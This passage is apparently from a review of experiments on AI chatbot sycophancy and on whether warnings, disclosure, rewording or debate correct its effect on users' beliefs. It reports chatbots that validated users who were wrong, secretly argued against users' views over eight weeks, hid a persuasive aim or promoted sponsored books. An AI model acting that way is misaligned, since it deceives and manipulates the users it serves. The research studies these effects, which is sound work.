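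Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning, for instance towards sending a lot or a little. They then either decided straight away or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. They normally told the chatbot their leaning in their opening message. Half of the chatbots ran on GPT-4o and half on GPT-5.2. Some had ordinary instructions, and others had an extra line about helping participants feel confident in their leaning.

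To measure the chatbot's slant, the researchers listed considerations on each side of each decision and had another model record which ones came up. On average, 62 per cent of the points the ordinary chatbot raised favoured the participant's leaning, compared with 77 per cent when the extra line was added. The ordinary chatbot's slant was typical of the market, since all 54 other models they tested also favoured the user's side, though about two thirds of them were less slanted.

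The ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, though its slant should have driven them apart if they had taken it at face value. Without a chatbot, the two sides' final choices differed by 1.03 standard deviations (a common measure of how much people's choices vary). With the ordinary chatbot, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, a reduction of about a fifth. It narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the only statistically supported widening was in a task that asked how much people would pay for coffee. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict the result, and 82 per cent expected the two sides to move apart.

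Part of this reduction may have come from random changes of mind. Three of the tasks made people choose between only two options, so switching at random would also have narrowed the gap. When the researchers used participants' certainty about those choices instead of the choices themselves, the overall reduction fell to 0.13. But random changes can't explain why people also became more accurate on questions that had a right answer.

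The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap roughly where it had been without any chatbot, so sycophancy cancelled the ordinary chatbot's moderating influence. The share of supporting points predicted this effect better than flattery or expressions of agreement did. Conlon and Schwardmann agree with Rathje and colleagues that which points a chatbot raises matters more than its compliments.

### How both results can be true

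Agreement can push people towards their leanings even when a conversation as a whole pulls them away, because the pull depends on which points are new to them. Suppose a user has thought of three reasons to believe that eggs are harmful and none to doubt it. If each reason doubles the odds, and the user started at even odds, they are now at 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. An assistant then offers five points. The user has already thought of three of the supporting ones but none of the opposing ones, and updates only on what is new:

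| What the assistant offers | What is new to the user | Belief, starting from 89% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 supporting points, 2 opposing | 2 opposing | 67% |
| 4 supporting, 1 opposing | 1 supporting, 1 opposing | 89% |
| 5 supporting | 2 supporting | 97% |

The answer in the first row favours the user's side by three to two, about the same slant as the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and still makes the user less sure. At four to one, close to the slant of the more sycophantic chatbot, the effect disappears. Only a completely one-sided answer makes the user more certain. This user takes every point at face value and discounts nothing. The first answer moderates their view because it includes two objections they hadn't thought of.

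The example depends on the user recognising their own reasons when the assistant repeats them. A user with complete correlation neglect would count those three reasons again, and the first answer would move them from 89 to 94 per cent. So an assistant with the same mild slant could make one person's views more moderate and another's more extreme.

This helps explain the pattern across experiments. Batista and Griffiths' confirming chatbot offered only sequences that fitted the guess, so it was like the last row of the table. The chatbots that made people more extreme in Rathje and colleagues' experiments were instructed to validate, and standard models did not have this effect. Political topics may also leave less room for moderation than the question of how much of $3 to send a stranger whose payment might get lost, which few people have thought hard about. Someone who has argued about abortion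 for years has already heard the other side's points.

The results also depend on what is being compared. Cheng and colleagues compared an agreeable chatbot with a critical one. If Conlon and Schwardmann had compared only their two chatbots, they would have found that more sycophancy keeps people closer to their original leanings, a result much like the other studies'. They found moderation because they also had a group with no chatbot. That comparison matches the choice most people face when they wonder whether to ask an assistant about eggs.

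This reassurance has limits. The chatbot was instructed to keep its replies to about two sentences, and most of the decisions had little to do with anyone's identity or pride. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that agreement could do more harm where identity or pride is involved, citing the work on politics and personal conflicts. They also measured choices, and a user can become too sure of a choice without making a more extreme one.

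### Whether people allowed for the slant

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that participants may have adjusted for sycophancy, as an employer discounts top marks from a school that gives them to everybody. They offer this as one of several possible explanations and don't test it directly, so their results don't establish that users see through sycophancy.

The main results of these experiments don't show whether people discount the slant, because people who do and people who don't could behave in much the same way. Someone who discounted it would give extra weight to an opposing point from a chatbot that usually agrees, and so would move away from their leaning. But the user in the egg example also moved away, without discounting anything. The results for the more sycophantic chatbot fit both explanations too. People may have stayed where they were because they discounted it heavily and learned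 little from it, or because they took it at face value and its new points for and against cancelled out.

Two other findings suggest that people didn't fully correct for the slant. The more sycophantic chatbot increased participants' certainty about their answers more than the ordinary one did, but it seems to have improved their accuracy less, though the difference in accuracy wasn't always statistically significant. People who properly allowed for the slant should have gained less certainty from the less informative conversation. Also, participants who named sycophancy or flattery as a drawback of AI responded to the ordinary chatbot no differently from those who didn't, so worrying about flattery in general apparently didn't lead people to correct for it.

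A direct test would give people the same slanted points and vary what they know about how the chatbot chose them, using questions where researchers can calculate the right response. None of these experiments both varied that knowledge and used such questions. In a trial registered as *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, participants would see AI answers to multiple-choice questions, some on English and mathematics, and be paid for accurately judging how likely each answer is to be correct. This would come closer to a direct test in one respect, because it would show whether people's confidence in an AI matches how often it is right.

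### Eight weeks of covert argument

Nearly all of these conversations lasted a few minutes, and the researchers chose the subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a longer and more natural test with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

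Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger of AI, because in ordinary life people don't have to sit through a chatbot's argument.

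This chatbot tailored its arguments to users' beliefs in order to oppose them. Its effect was small, more likely because few users often talked to a chatbot about that policy than because they detected the slant or discounted it. A sycophantic assistant, by contrast, can slant its answer on whatever the user brings up, and people bring up what is on their minds. Someone who asks about eggs every week would get many more slanted answers than these participants probably did.

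The open conversation moved people's opinions about ten times as far, even though its purpose was not hidden. Like the challenging chatbot that people called biased, it changed opinions without seeming neutral. This needn't be an error, because good arguments should change opinions no matter who makes them. But it is another reason not to assume that knowing about a slant protects people from it.

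### The experiments compared

The main experiments differ in how strong the slant was and in what users knew or thought about it:

| Experiment | Design | Strength of slant | What users knew or thought | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batista and Griffiths | Number puzzle, 557 people | Confirming chatbot gave only examples that fitted the guess | Did not know how it chose examples | Confidence up 9.5 points; 8.4% found the rule, compared with 29.5% given random examples |
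| Rathje and colleagues | Political conversations, 3,285 people | Strong, with orders to validate | Thought the agreeable chatbot unbiased | More extreme and more certain; no effect from standard models |
| Cheng and colleagues | Imagined and real conflicts, 2,405 people | Strong, endorsing what the user did | Often thought it objective; an "AI" label lowered trust | Surer of being right and less willing to make amends than after criticism |
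| Naveed and Fain | Policy discussions, 200 people; emails, 198 people | Four levels, from objective to strongly sycophantic | Trusted the objective version less than the default | No detectable difference in how often opinions changed or in final writing |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 kinds of decision, 1,510 people | 62% or 77% of points on the user's side | Knew that chatbots might differ in style, but not in sycophancy | Opposite sides moved closer at 62%; no clear change at 77% |
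| *AI-Supported Information Seeking* | AI search on ranked-choice voting | For or against the policy, not fitted to the user | Some already knew about the policy and were less affected | Strong effect of slanted information, smaller effect of flattery |
| Velez and colleagues | Eight weeks of chatbot use, 3,160 people | Argued against the user's view when the topic came up | Argument was hidden in one group and open in another | Shift of 1 point when hidden, 21 points when open |

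## Whether warnings and disclosure correct beliefs

In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, users who knew that their chatbot might be sycophantic rarely became deluded. Real users would have to learn this somehow, and an on-screen notice is the easiest way to tell them. The notice could say only that they are talking to an AI, or warn that it may agree with them when they are wrong. It could state the AI's objective or the exact rule by which it chooses what to show. It could also ask users to consider what information is missing.

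Enke's experiment suggests that a warning's content matters a great deal, since a one-line hint about the missing numbers helped many people who already knew the exact rule. Most notices researchers have tested with chatbots give people much less useful information.

### Notices that identify an AI

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment with persuasive messages about public policies. The researchers labelled some messages as written by an AI and some as written by a person, and left others unlabelled. The messages shifted people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95 per cent of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far views shifted or how accurate people thought the messages were.

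In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults chat with a bot running GPT-5.6 Terra, which argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label, and another saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge before the chat and a banner throughout. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without the label and by 13.1 points with it. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of the label of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

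The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In the group without the label, 98 per cent knew this, and 29.5 per cent falsely remembered seeing a label. Labels may be more useful in a social media feed, where readers often can't tell who or what wrote a post.

Several laws rely on notices of this kind. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to ensure users know they are dealing with an AI. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires the same of companion chatbots if a reasonable person might otherwise take them for human. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, cite the California law and a New York bill, S9051B, which would prohibit AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors. Notices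 that a chatbot is an AI may well stop people from mistaking it for a person, but there is no reason to expect them to help anyone allow for filtering, because they contain no information about it.

### Warnings that the AI may agree too readily

Ibrahim and colleagues tested more informative notices on 2,610 people. Each participant had been in a dispute similar to one of four examples, such as excluding someone, and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. One group saw no banner. The others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout the conversation:

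- The basic banner stated that the chatbot was an AI and not a human.
- The sycophancy banner added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The impact banner also added that this has been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The basic banner had no detectable effect. The other two lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, trust in its performance by 0.11, and people's stated likelihood of using it again by 0.11 to 0.15. People still felt about as understood and validated by it as they did without a banner.

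If the warnings protected people, they should also have made them less sure of being in the right and more willing to make amends. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with 95 per cent confidence intervals (the range of effects that are reasonably compatible with the data) in brackets:

| Banner | Perceived objectivity | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
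| Basic | No detectable change | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Sycophancy | −0.11 | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Impact | −0.11 | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Warnings may still have a small benefit, although Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that they shift perceptions without reducing influence, and so may give a false sense of protection. The researchers had decided in advance to say a banner had no meaningful benefit only if its interval excluded a benefit of 0.15 or more. For people's belief that they were right, the intervals for the sycophancy and impact banners extend to about 0.2 in the helpful direction, so neither banner meets that standard. For willingness to make amends, the impact banner meets it but the sycophancy banner doesn't.

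It is also uncertain whether the banners affected ratings more than beliefs. Perceived objectivity fell by 0.11, and belief in being right fell by 0.08 and 0.09. Only the fall in perceived objectivity was statistically significant, but the falls are so close in size that the banners may have affected both measures about equally.

Every participant in the study used the sycophantic chatbot, so we don't know how much it influenced them or what share of that influence a banner removed. The study also had no Bayesian benchmark, because nobody knew how far each participant was actually in the right.

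A user who knew this chatbot's instructions could easily have worked out that its endorsement was no evidence, because it would have endorsed anybody. But the banners warned only that it "may" agree with people who are wrong, without indicating how often. Suppose an assistant endorses 95 per cent of users who are right. If it also endorses half of those who are wrong, a user who was 50 per cent sure of being right should become 66 per cent sure after an endorsement. If it endorses 90 per cent of those who are wrong, the user should become only 51 per cent sure. The banner would be accurate in both cases, so users could not tell from it which one applied.

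A warning that doesn't change people's beliefs might still help over time if it leads them to use a sycophantic chatbot less. People who saw the longer banners said they were less likely to return, but the experiment didn't measure whether they did.

#### Other tests of the same warning

Ye, Kraut and Rathje (2026), who write of "sycophancy blindness", tested written and video warnings. Across 3,982 people, the warnings had a pooled effect of −0.23 on how objective the chatbot seemed and −0.04 on how far attitudes changed. The gap between the two effects is much wider than in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, and it is better evidence that a warning can lower users' opinion of a chatbot while doing little to reduce its influence on them. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Marvel and Ju, in which warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI caused in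 political discussions.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons why people might accept a warning and then not act on it. A sycophantic chatbot may influence people by making them feel understood, and the banners didn't change that feeling. They cite earlier research on flattery between people, which still affects behaviour when the person being flattered knows it is insincere. People may also think the warning applies to other users, since they often accept that a bias exists but doubt they have it themselves.

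The laboratory work on selection suggests another reason. A banner keeps reminding people that the chatbot is agreeable, but it doesn't bring to mind anything specific the chatbot has left out. Someone describing a quarrel with their sister would need to think of what the sister might say, and the banner doesn't prompt them to.

#### Teaching people to ask better questions

Users could also respond to a warning by changing what they ask, so that the assistant has less of their opinion to agree with. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, trained people to do this and scored the results against expert answers. Their 60 participants, who had little experience with chatbots, ranked items by importance for survival in various emergencies. They ranked the items alone, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o, and then submitted a final ranking. They did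 this twice before the training and twice after.

The participants' mistakes carried over into the assistant's advice. On average, 2.2 of the items they first chose were not among the experts' choices, and each additional wrong item was associated with about 0.26 more wrong items in the assistant's recommendations. Participants whose errors the assistant repeated more often had worse final rankings.

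All the participants then watched a video warning them about sycophancy. About half went on to learn general tips for writing clear prompts, while the others learned to keep their own assumptions out of their prompts, ask for criticism and request evidence. After this second kind of training, the assistant was much less likely to put a wrong item in the same position as the user had. But it repeated just as many of the wrong items overall, and people's final rankings were no more accurate.

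With so few participants, the experiment could have detected only a large improvement. It also can't show whether the warning helped, because both groups received it. Still, it is one of the few tests that scored people's conclusions. If it had measured only how closely the assistant copied its users, the training would have looked like a success.

### Revealing an intention to persuade

A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment got a card that said they were talking to an AI and named the policy it would argue for. The card also said that the chatbot would use facts and expert opinions to persuade them, and it quoted part of the chatbot's instructions, including an order to keep its aim secret. Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points in this group, about half as much as in the other two groups.

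About 15 per cent of people in this group openly disagreed with the chatbot at some point, compared with 7 per cent of those who saw no disclosure. They also wrote slightly more messages than the others did, so they hadn't simply stopped listening. About a fifth could not correctly recall the disclosure afterwards, so its effect on those who took it in was probably larger than the average.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, got a similar result with a vaguer message. They warned people that AI models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and "may present information in a biased or selective way". In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In another, 1,216 each discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and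 some were also told which side the chatbot would take.

Pooling both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48 per cent. Knowing in advance which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference, perhaps because people could tell once it began to argue.

The 48 per cent is an average of the percentage reductions across topics. The average reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale, or about a quarter of the average 8.4-point shift without a warning. The two calculations weight the topics differently, so a quarter isn't necessarily a better estimate than 48 per cent. Some of the shift may also have come from extreme answers drifting towards the middle when people answered the same question again, which a warning wouldn't prevent.

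#### Whether half is the right amount

Neither experiment can show that people corrected by the right amount, because no one knows how much the arguments should have moved them. In the earlier example of three egg studies, the right discount depends on how the assistant chose the studies, so a fixed discount can be right only by luck. A user who takes the studies at face value goes from 50 to 93 per cent, and a user who moves half as far because of a warning stops at about 71 per cent. If the assistant chose the three from ten studies to suit the user, the correct answer is 62 per cent, so the warned user's χ is 0.3. If it chose them from thirty, the correct answer is 50 per cent and χ is 0.5. If it picked three at random, the correct answer is 93 per cent, and the warned user has moved only about half as far as they should have.

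#### Resisting an opponent and resisting an ally

These results may not carry over to sycophantic assistants, because the chatbots in Orchinik and Rand's experiments usually argued against the participant's view (they took a random side with people who started near the middle). The warning therefore gave people a reason to keep their existing beliefs. If an assistant agrees with its user, heeding the same warning would mean discounting support the user welcomes. Hagenbach and Saucet's participants were less sceptical when scepticism led to an unwelcome conclusion, so we should expect warnings to work less well when the assistant is sycophantic.

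Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's data could provide a test. Their chatbot argued for its assigned policy whatever the participant thought, so some people already agreed with it, and it was instructed to make them agree even more. It would be encouraging if disclosure protected these people as well as it protected opponents. They found no significant difference between the two groups in how disclosure affected people's anger or how much they argued in their heads, but they don't report this comparison for how far attitudes moved.

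### When the doubt is misplaced

People who resist an AI's arguments are better off only if the arguments would have misled them. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, the chatbot was used to correct mistakes. The 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant discussed one of these beliefs with GPT-4.1 over three rounds. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making anything up.

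Before the conversation, some people read a general notice that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. Others read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. A stronger version of this message added true information about donations and statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

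| Message before the chat | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| AI may be biased in general | No detectable change |
| ChatGPT leans towards the other party | Reduced by 23% |
| The same, with details about Altman | Reduced by 28% |

The party messages made people less accurate, if we take the economists' consensus as the correct answer. Without a message, 34 per cent of participants gave up their mistaken belief completely, compared with 22 per cent of those who received the strongest message.

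DiGiuseppe and Robison's results also suggest that people treated the messages as a reason to resist whatever the chatbot argued, rather than correcting for a particular slant. A Republican who supports rent control and has just read that ChatGPT leans left should, if reasoning carefully, give extra weight to its arguments against rent control, because they go against its supposed leaning. But the messages reduced persuasion whether or not the participant's mistaken belief matched their own party's usual position. People also wrote longer replies and argued more, which could equally reflect careful thinking or a search for reasons not to change their minds.

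It is unclear why the general notice had no effect here when Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked, but the wording may explain it. Orchinik and Rand warned of motives and manipulation, while DiGiuseppe and Robison's notice described a flaw that developers were trying to fix and called AI systems "helpful tools". People may resist a source more when they think it is working against them than when they think it is merely imperfect. The usual warning about sycophancy describes a chatbot that is too nice, so it is unlikely to make people think the chatbot is working against them.

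None of these studies told participants that the AI leans towards their own side. That message would describe a sycophantic assistant more accurately than the messages tested, but some people might take it as a recommendation.

### Promoted books and suggested sentences

Disclosure has worked less well when an AI influences people through the options it offers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to keep, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". With the search engine, which placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent of people chose one, close to the 20 per cent expected by chance. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2 per cent did.

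Another group used the same chatbot but knew in advance that it would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of them. In this group, 55.5 per cent chose a sponsored book, 5.7 points lower than without the disclosure. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with groups of this size the true reduction could be as large as about 12 points, which would still leave most of the chatbot's influence in place.

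The people who had this warning seem to have made little use of it. When the researchers asked them afterwards which products the chatbot had favoured, their average accuracy was only 35 per cent, although the labels had been on the screen. The researchers then explained the whole experiment and let everyone exchange their book for a dollar. About 5 per cent more people gave up their book, and the figure was nearly the same for those who had known about the promotion all along.

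People who chose sponsored books were as likely as everyone else to prefer their book to the dollar, so we can't say they chose badly. But because the sponsored books were selected at random, the chatbot's promotion of them was not evidence that they were better. People who fully discounted the promotion would have chosen sponsored books about a fifth of the time.

Warnings also failed in an experiment with writing assistants that suggested biased text as people typed. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in their attitudes towards the assistant's position. Most people thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced, and denied that the assistant had influenced them.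 According to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, suggestions during writing influenced people more than similar suggestions in static text.

The political conversations may have had different results because people who know that a chatbot wants to change their mind can argue back. They have less to argue with when an AI recommends a book they have never heard of or completes their sentence, because they would have to think of the books or sentences it didn't suggest. An assistant that shows a user three real studies about eggs seems closer to this situation than to a political debate, because each study is sound and the problem is which studies are missing. The experiments differ in too many other ways for us to be sure that this explains the difference.

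### Rating a source and resisting it

Ye, Kraut and Rathje's warnings lowered people's opinion of a chatbot much more than they reduced its influence. By contrast, Orchinik and Rand's warnings reduced the effect of the conversations without significantly reducing trust in generative AI, which fell by less than one point on a 100-point scale. The trust question was about AI in general, so it doesn't show what people thought of the chatbot that had argued with them.

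Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, found a similar pattern with a longer form of training. Their participants played the part of a language model in a game, where they predicted the next word in a text, imitated good answers, and learned to prefer answers that a reward system scored highly. Some examples showed how models learn to persuade. A control group watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a persuasive chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money from them for no stated reason, or helped them book a hotel while featuring certain hotels.

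The game reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42 per cent. If half of the control group were persuaded, for example, about 37 per cent of the trained group would be. The evidence is fairly weak, since only 274 people took part and the result was barely significant. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups. In the hotel task, people who had played the game rated the chatbot as more ethical than the control group did, although fewer of them chose the hotel it was promoting.

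It isn't clear that the game made people more discerning. The trained group gave in less often in all three situations, including the request for a genuine charity. Among those who did pay, trained participants gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot with no cause, which Fan and colleagues take as a sign of discernment. But these comparisons include only the small groups who chose to pay, so the differences could easily be due to chance or to who paid.

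A developer who tests a warning by asking users how much they trust the assistant might therefore keep a warning that lowers trust without changing what people believe, or drop one that protects people without lowering their trust. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, however, the strongest party message reduced persuasion as well as general trust in AI and ratings of how persuasive the chatbot was. So people can connect what they think of a source with what they accept from it, but the studies of sycophancy warnings suggest that they don't reliably do so when the source agrees with them.

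### Disclosing the adviser's incentives

Research on human advisers shows that disclosure can leave people worse off even when they react to it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of jars of coins. Each person had an adviser who could examine the jars more closely, and some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When the researchers disclosed this incentive, people discounted the advice. But the advisers also exaggerated more, and the discount was too small to make up for it, so people earned less than when the incentive was secret.

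The same researchers ran further experiments in 2011. They again found that advisers gave more biased advice after disclosure, partly because they felt the warning gave them permission to, and that people didn't discount the advice enough.

The experiments with chatbots have mostly excluded this danger by design. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot, for example, had no information about what participants had seen, so it could not have argued harder to make up for the disclosure. A deployed assistant's instructions or users might well mention its warning label. Its developer could also see the label as a substitute for making the model less sycophantic.

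Even when Cain and colleagues' participants knew about an adviser's incentive, they didn't know how much the adviser would exaggerate because of it. An AI user who knows that an assistant "may agree" with them has the same difficulty.

### Disclosing the selection rule

The EU's regulation on political advertising already requires disclosure of something closer to a selection rule. People who receive a targeted advertisement must be able to learn who paid for it and, if the advertiser used personal data, the main criteria and logic used to target them. The regulation doesn't cover chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest it as a model for them. In a comparable notice, an assistant might tell users that it chose which studies to show based on their earlier remarks about eggs.

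No published experiment appears to have told people that an AI selects what to show them based on their existing beliefs and then scored their beliefs against a correct answer. Enke's participants knew a similar selection rule and had a correct answer to find, but their source was a simple program that displayed numbers. Koyuturk and colleagues had expert answers but warned every participant, so there was no unwarned group for comparison. Conlon and Schwardmann used some tasks with correct answers and measured how far the chatbot's points favoured each user's leaning, but no group learned about this slant.

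Telling people how accurate an AI is would not be enough. When Kovach and colleagues did this, it made little difference to how people revised their beliefs. An accuracy rate also measures how often an assistant's statements are right, so it can miss selective filtering, because the studies a selective assistant shows can all be real.

A short notice asking people to think about missing evidence worked well in the laboratory, but it also hasn't been tested with chatbots. Orchinik and Rand's warning mentioned selective information along with manipulation and hidden motives, so we can't tell which part people responded to. The training in Koyuturk and colleagues' experiment included asking the assistant for criticism, which might bring out missing points, but this was also only one of several elements.

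Disclosing the exact rule would also be difficult in practice. Enke could describe the program's rule in a few sentences because a person had written it, but a commercial assistant's selection habits come from its training, and the audits found that they vary by topic and between versions. A developer could still measure these habits and publish the results. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, for example, 62 per cent of the ordinary chatbot's points favoured the user's leaning. A user who saw such a figure beside an answer would know how strong the slant usually was, but would still have to work out how to use it.

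## Showing people what was left out

Users who are warned about selection still have to work out what is missing. If the assistant supplies the missing evidence, they only have to weigh it. Enke's control group, which saw stand-ins for the missing numbers, did this almost perfectly.

### Searches that lean towards an answer

Users can miss evidence because of how they word their questions. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 people. The topics were caffeine, other foods and drinks, petrol prices, crime, nuclear energy, the coronavirus, bitcoin, and ageing and mental ability. Most studies used Google or a custom search engine, but three used AI: ChatGPT, a custom chatbot built on it, and Microsoft's Bing with GPT-4.

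People tended to word searches in ways that fit what they already believed. In one study, 713 people each named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. The worse they thought it was for them, the more their search terms leaned towards risks (a correlation of 0.34), although only 8 per cent said they were trying to confirm a belief. On other topics the correlations were weaker, between 0.13 and 0.24, and most search terms were neutral.

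To test whether the wording of a search affects beliefs, the researchers randomly assigned people one of two opposite searches, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, the two groups' beliefs afterwards differed by 0.3 to 1.4 standard deviations, in the direction of their searches. In another study, 52 per cent of students who had searched for the benefits of caffeine chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36 per cent of those who had searched for its risks.

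ChatGPT's answers to opposite queries had a similar effect. On three of four topics, they left people about half a standard deviation apart even though they acknowledged the other side, so a brief caveat evidently doesn't make up for the missing evidence.

A smaller test suggests that people don't allow for how a search term selects results. All 251 participants saw the same balanced results about caffeine, but some thought these came from a search for benefits and others from a search for risks. Someone who searches for benefits and still finds several risks should take those risks more seriously than someone who searched for risks, but there was no detectable difference between the groups' beliefs.

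### Reminding users or broadening the results

Leung and Urminsky tried two ways of getting users to correct for narrow searches themselves. A second search didn't help; people's final beliefs were at least as closely tied to their initial ones as after a single search. The other approach was to ask people beforehand how their beliefs might differ if they had used the opposite search term. This reduced the gap between those who searched for caffeine's benefits and those who searched for its risks from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale.

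The researchers then changed the results without telling participants. In the chatbot version, 793 people asked about age and mental ability in their own words. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to give half of them a relevant and accurate answer, and the other half a balanced answer with pros and cons. Both kinds of answer were limited to about 250 words. People who read the balanced answer viewed ageing more positively than the other group, by 0.58 points. Broader results from the custom search engine shifted views by similar amounts.

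Leung and Urminsky conclude that changing the results works better than prompting users, but they never tested the two side by side. Their figures also measure different things, since the reminder narrowed a gap between people who ran opposite searches, while the broader answers moved a group's average. The test with identical caffeine results supports their conclusion better, because giving everyone the same evidence left no detectable gap, while the reminder left about half of it. None of this shows that people became more accurate, because these questions had no agreed answer to score them against.

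In *MetaCues* (2026), an experiment with 146 people, those who were prompted to think critically while searching with an AI ended up more confident in their opinions than those who weren't. Their confidence may have been justified because they searched better, but a user who still sees one-sided evidence could become more confident without good reason.

### Turning an opinion into a question

A developer can also remove the user's opinion before the assistant answers. In *Ask Don't Tell*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions and ten other versions of each. For example, they reworded "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?" as a plain statement, as a statement beginning "I believe that…", and as one beginning "I am convinced that…". They gave all 440 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5,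 and had two AI graders score the replies for signs of sycophancy, such as flattery and avoiding disagreement.

Questions drew almost no sycophancy. Scores for the other versions were 24 percentage points higher on the graders' scale, and they rose with the certainty the user expressed. The researchers then compared three ways of handling a prompt that wasn't a question. The table shows how far each reduced sycophancy, in the log-odds units of their statistical model:

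| What the model did | Reduction in sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Followed an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.62 |
| Reworded the prompt as a question, then answered it | 0.97 |
| Answered a question that another model had reworded | 1.68 |

The last method probably works best because the answering model is never given the opinion. It receives the same question, "Do eggs cause cancer?", whether the user is convinced that they do or has just said so in passing. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" leaves the opinion in place, and helped less than the plain instruction.

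Automatic rewording doesn't depend on users changing their habits, unlike the training that Koyuturk and colleagues gave their participants. But it can discard useful information. For example, changing "I think I'm allergic to eggs because they give me a rash" to "Is the user allergic to eggs?" leaves out the rash. Dubois and colleagues tested only single replies, with no human readers, and their graders didn't check which facts a reply included. We therefore don't know whether rewording makes the evidence less one-sided or only the tone less agreeable.

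A reworded question can still lean one way. Leung and Urminsky noticed that Bing sometimes, but not consistently, made one-sided queries more balanced, turning "nuclear energy is good" into a search for "nuclear energy pros and cons". Opposite queries about caffeine still led Bing users to different beliefs.

Rewording also does nothing about a stored profile. Wang and colleagues' audit suggests that withholding the profile would restore many omitted options, but how this would affect beliefs is less clear. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people who received personalised replies moved further towards the truth than a control group. But the control group had no chatbot, so the benefit may have come from the replies rather than the personalisation. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) compares a standard chatbot with a personalised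 one, but both start by arguing against the user, whereas a sycophantic assistant agrees.

### Hearing both sides

The best evidence that two-sided answers improve accuracy comes from research on debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides who is right. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged whether specific claims were true before and after hearing from either two opposed copies of GPT-4o or a single copy that argued for a randomly chosen side. Because the side was random, the single AI agreed with the person about half the time:

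| What people heard | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| One AI that agreed with them | 60.0% | 61.3% |
| One AI that disagreed with them | 62.8% | 58.7% |

The second row is closest to what a sycophantic assistant does. When the AI agreed with people who were wrong, 81 per cent of them stayed wrong. An AI that always disagreed would not solve this, because about half of the people who started with the right answer gave it up when the AI argued against it.

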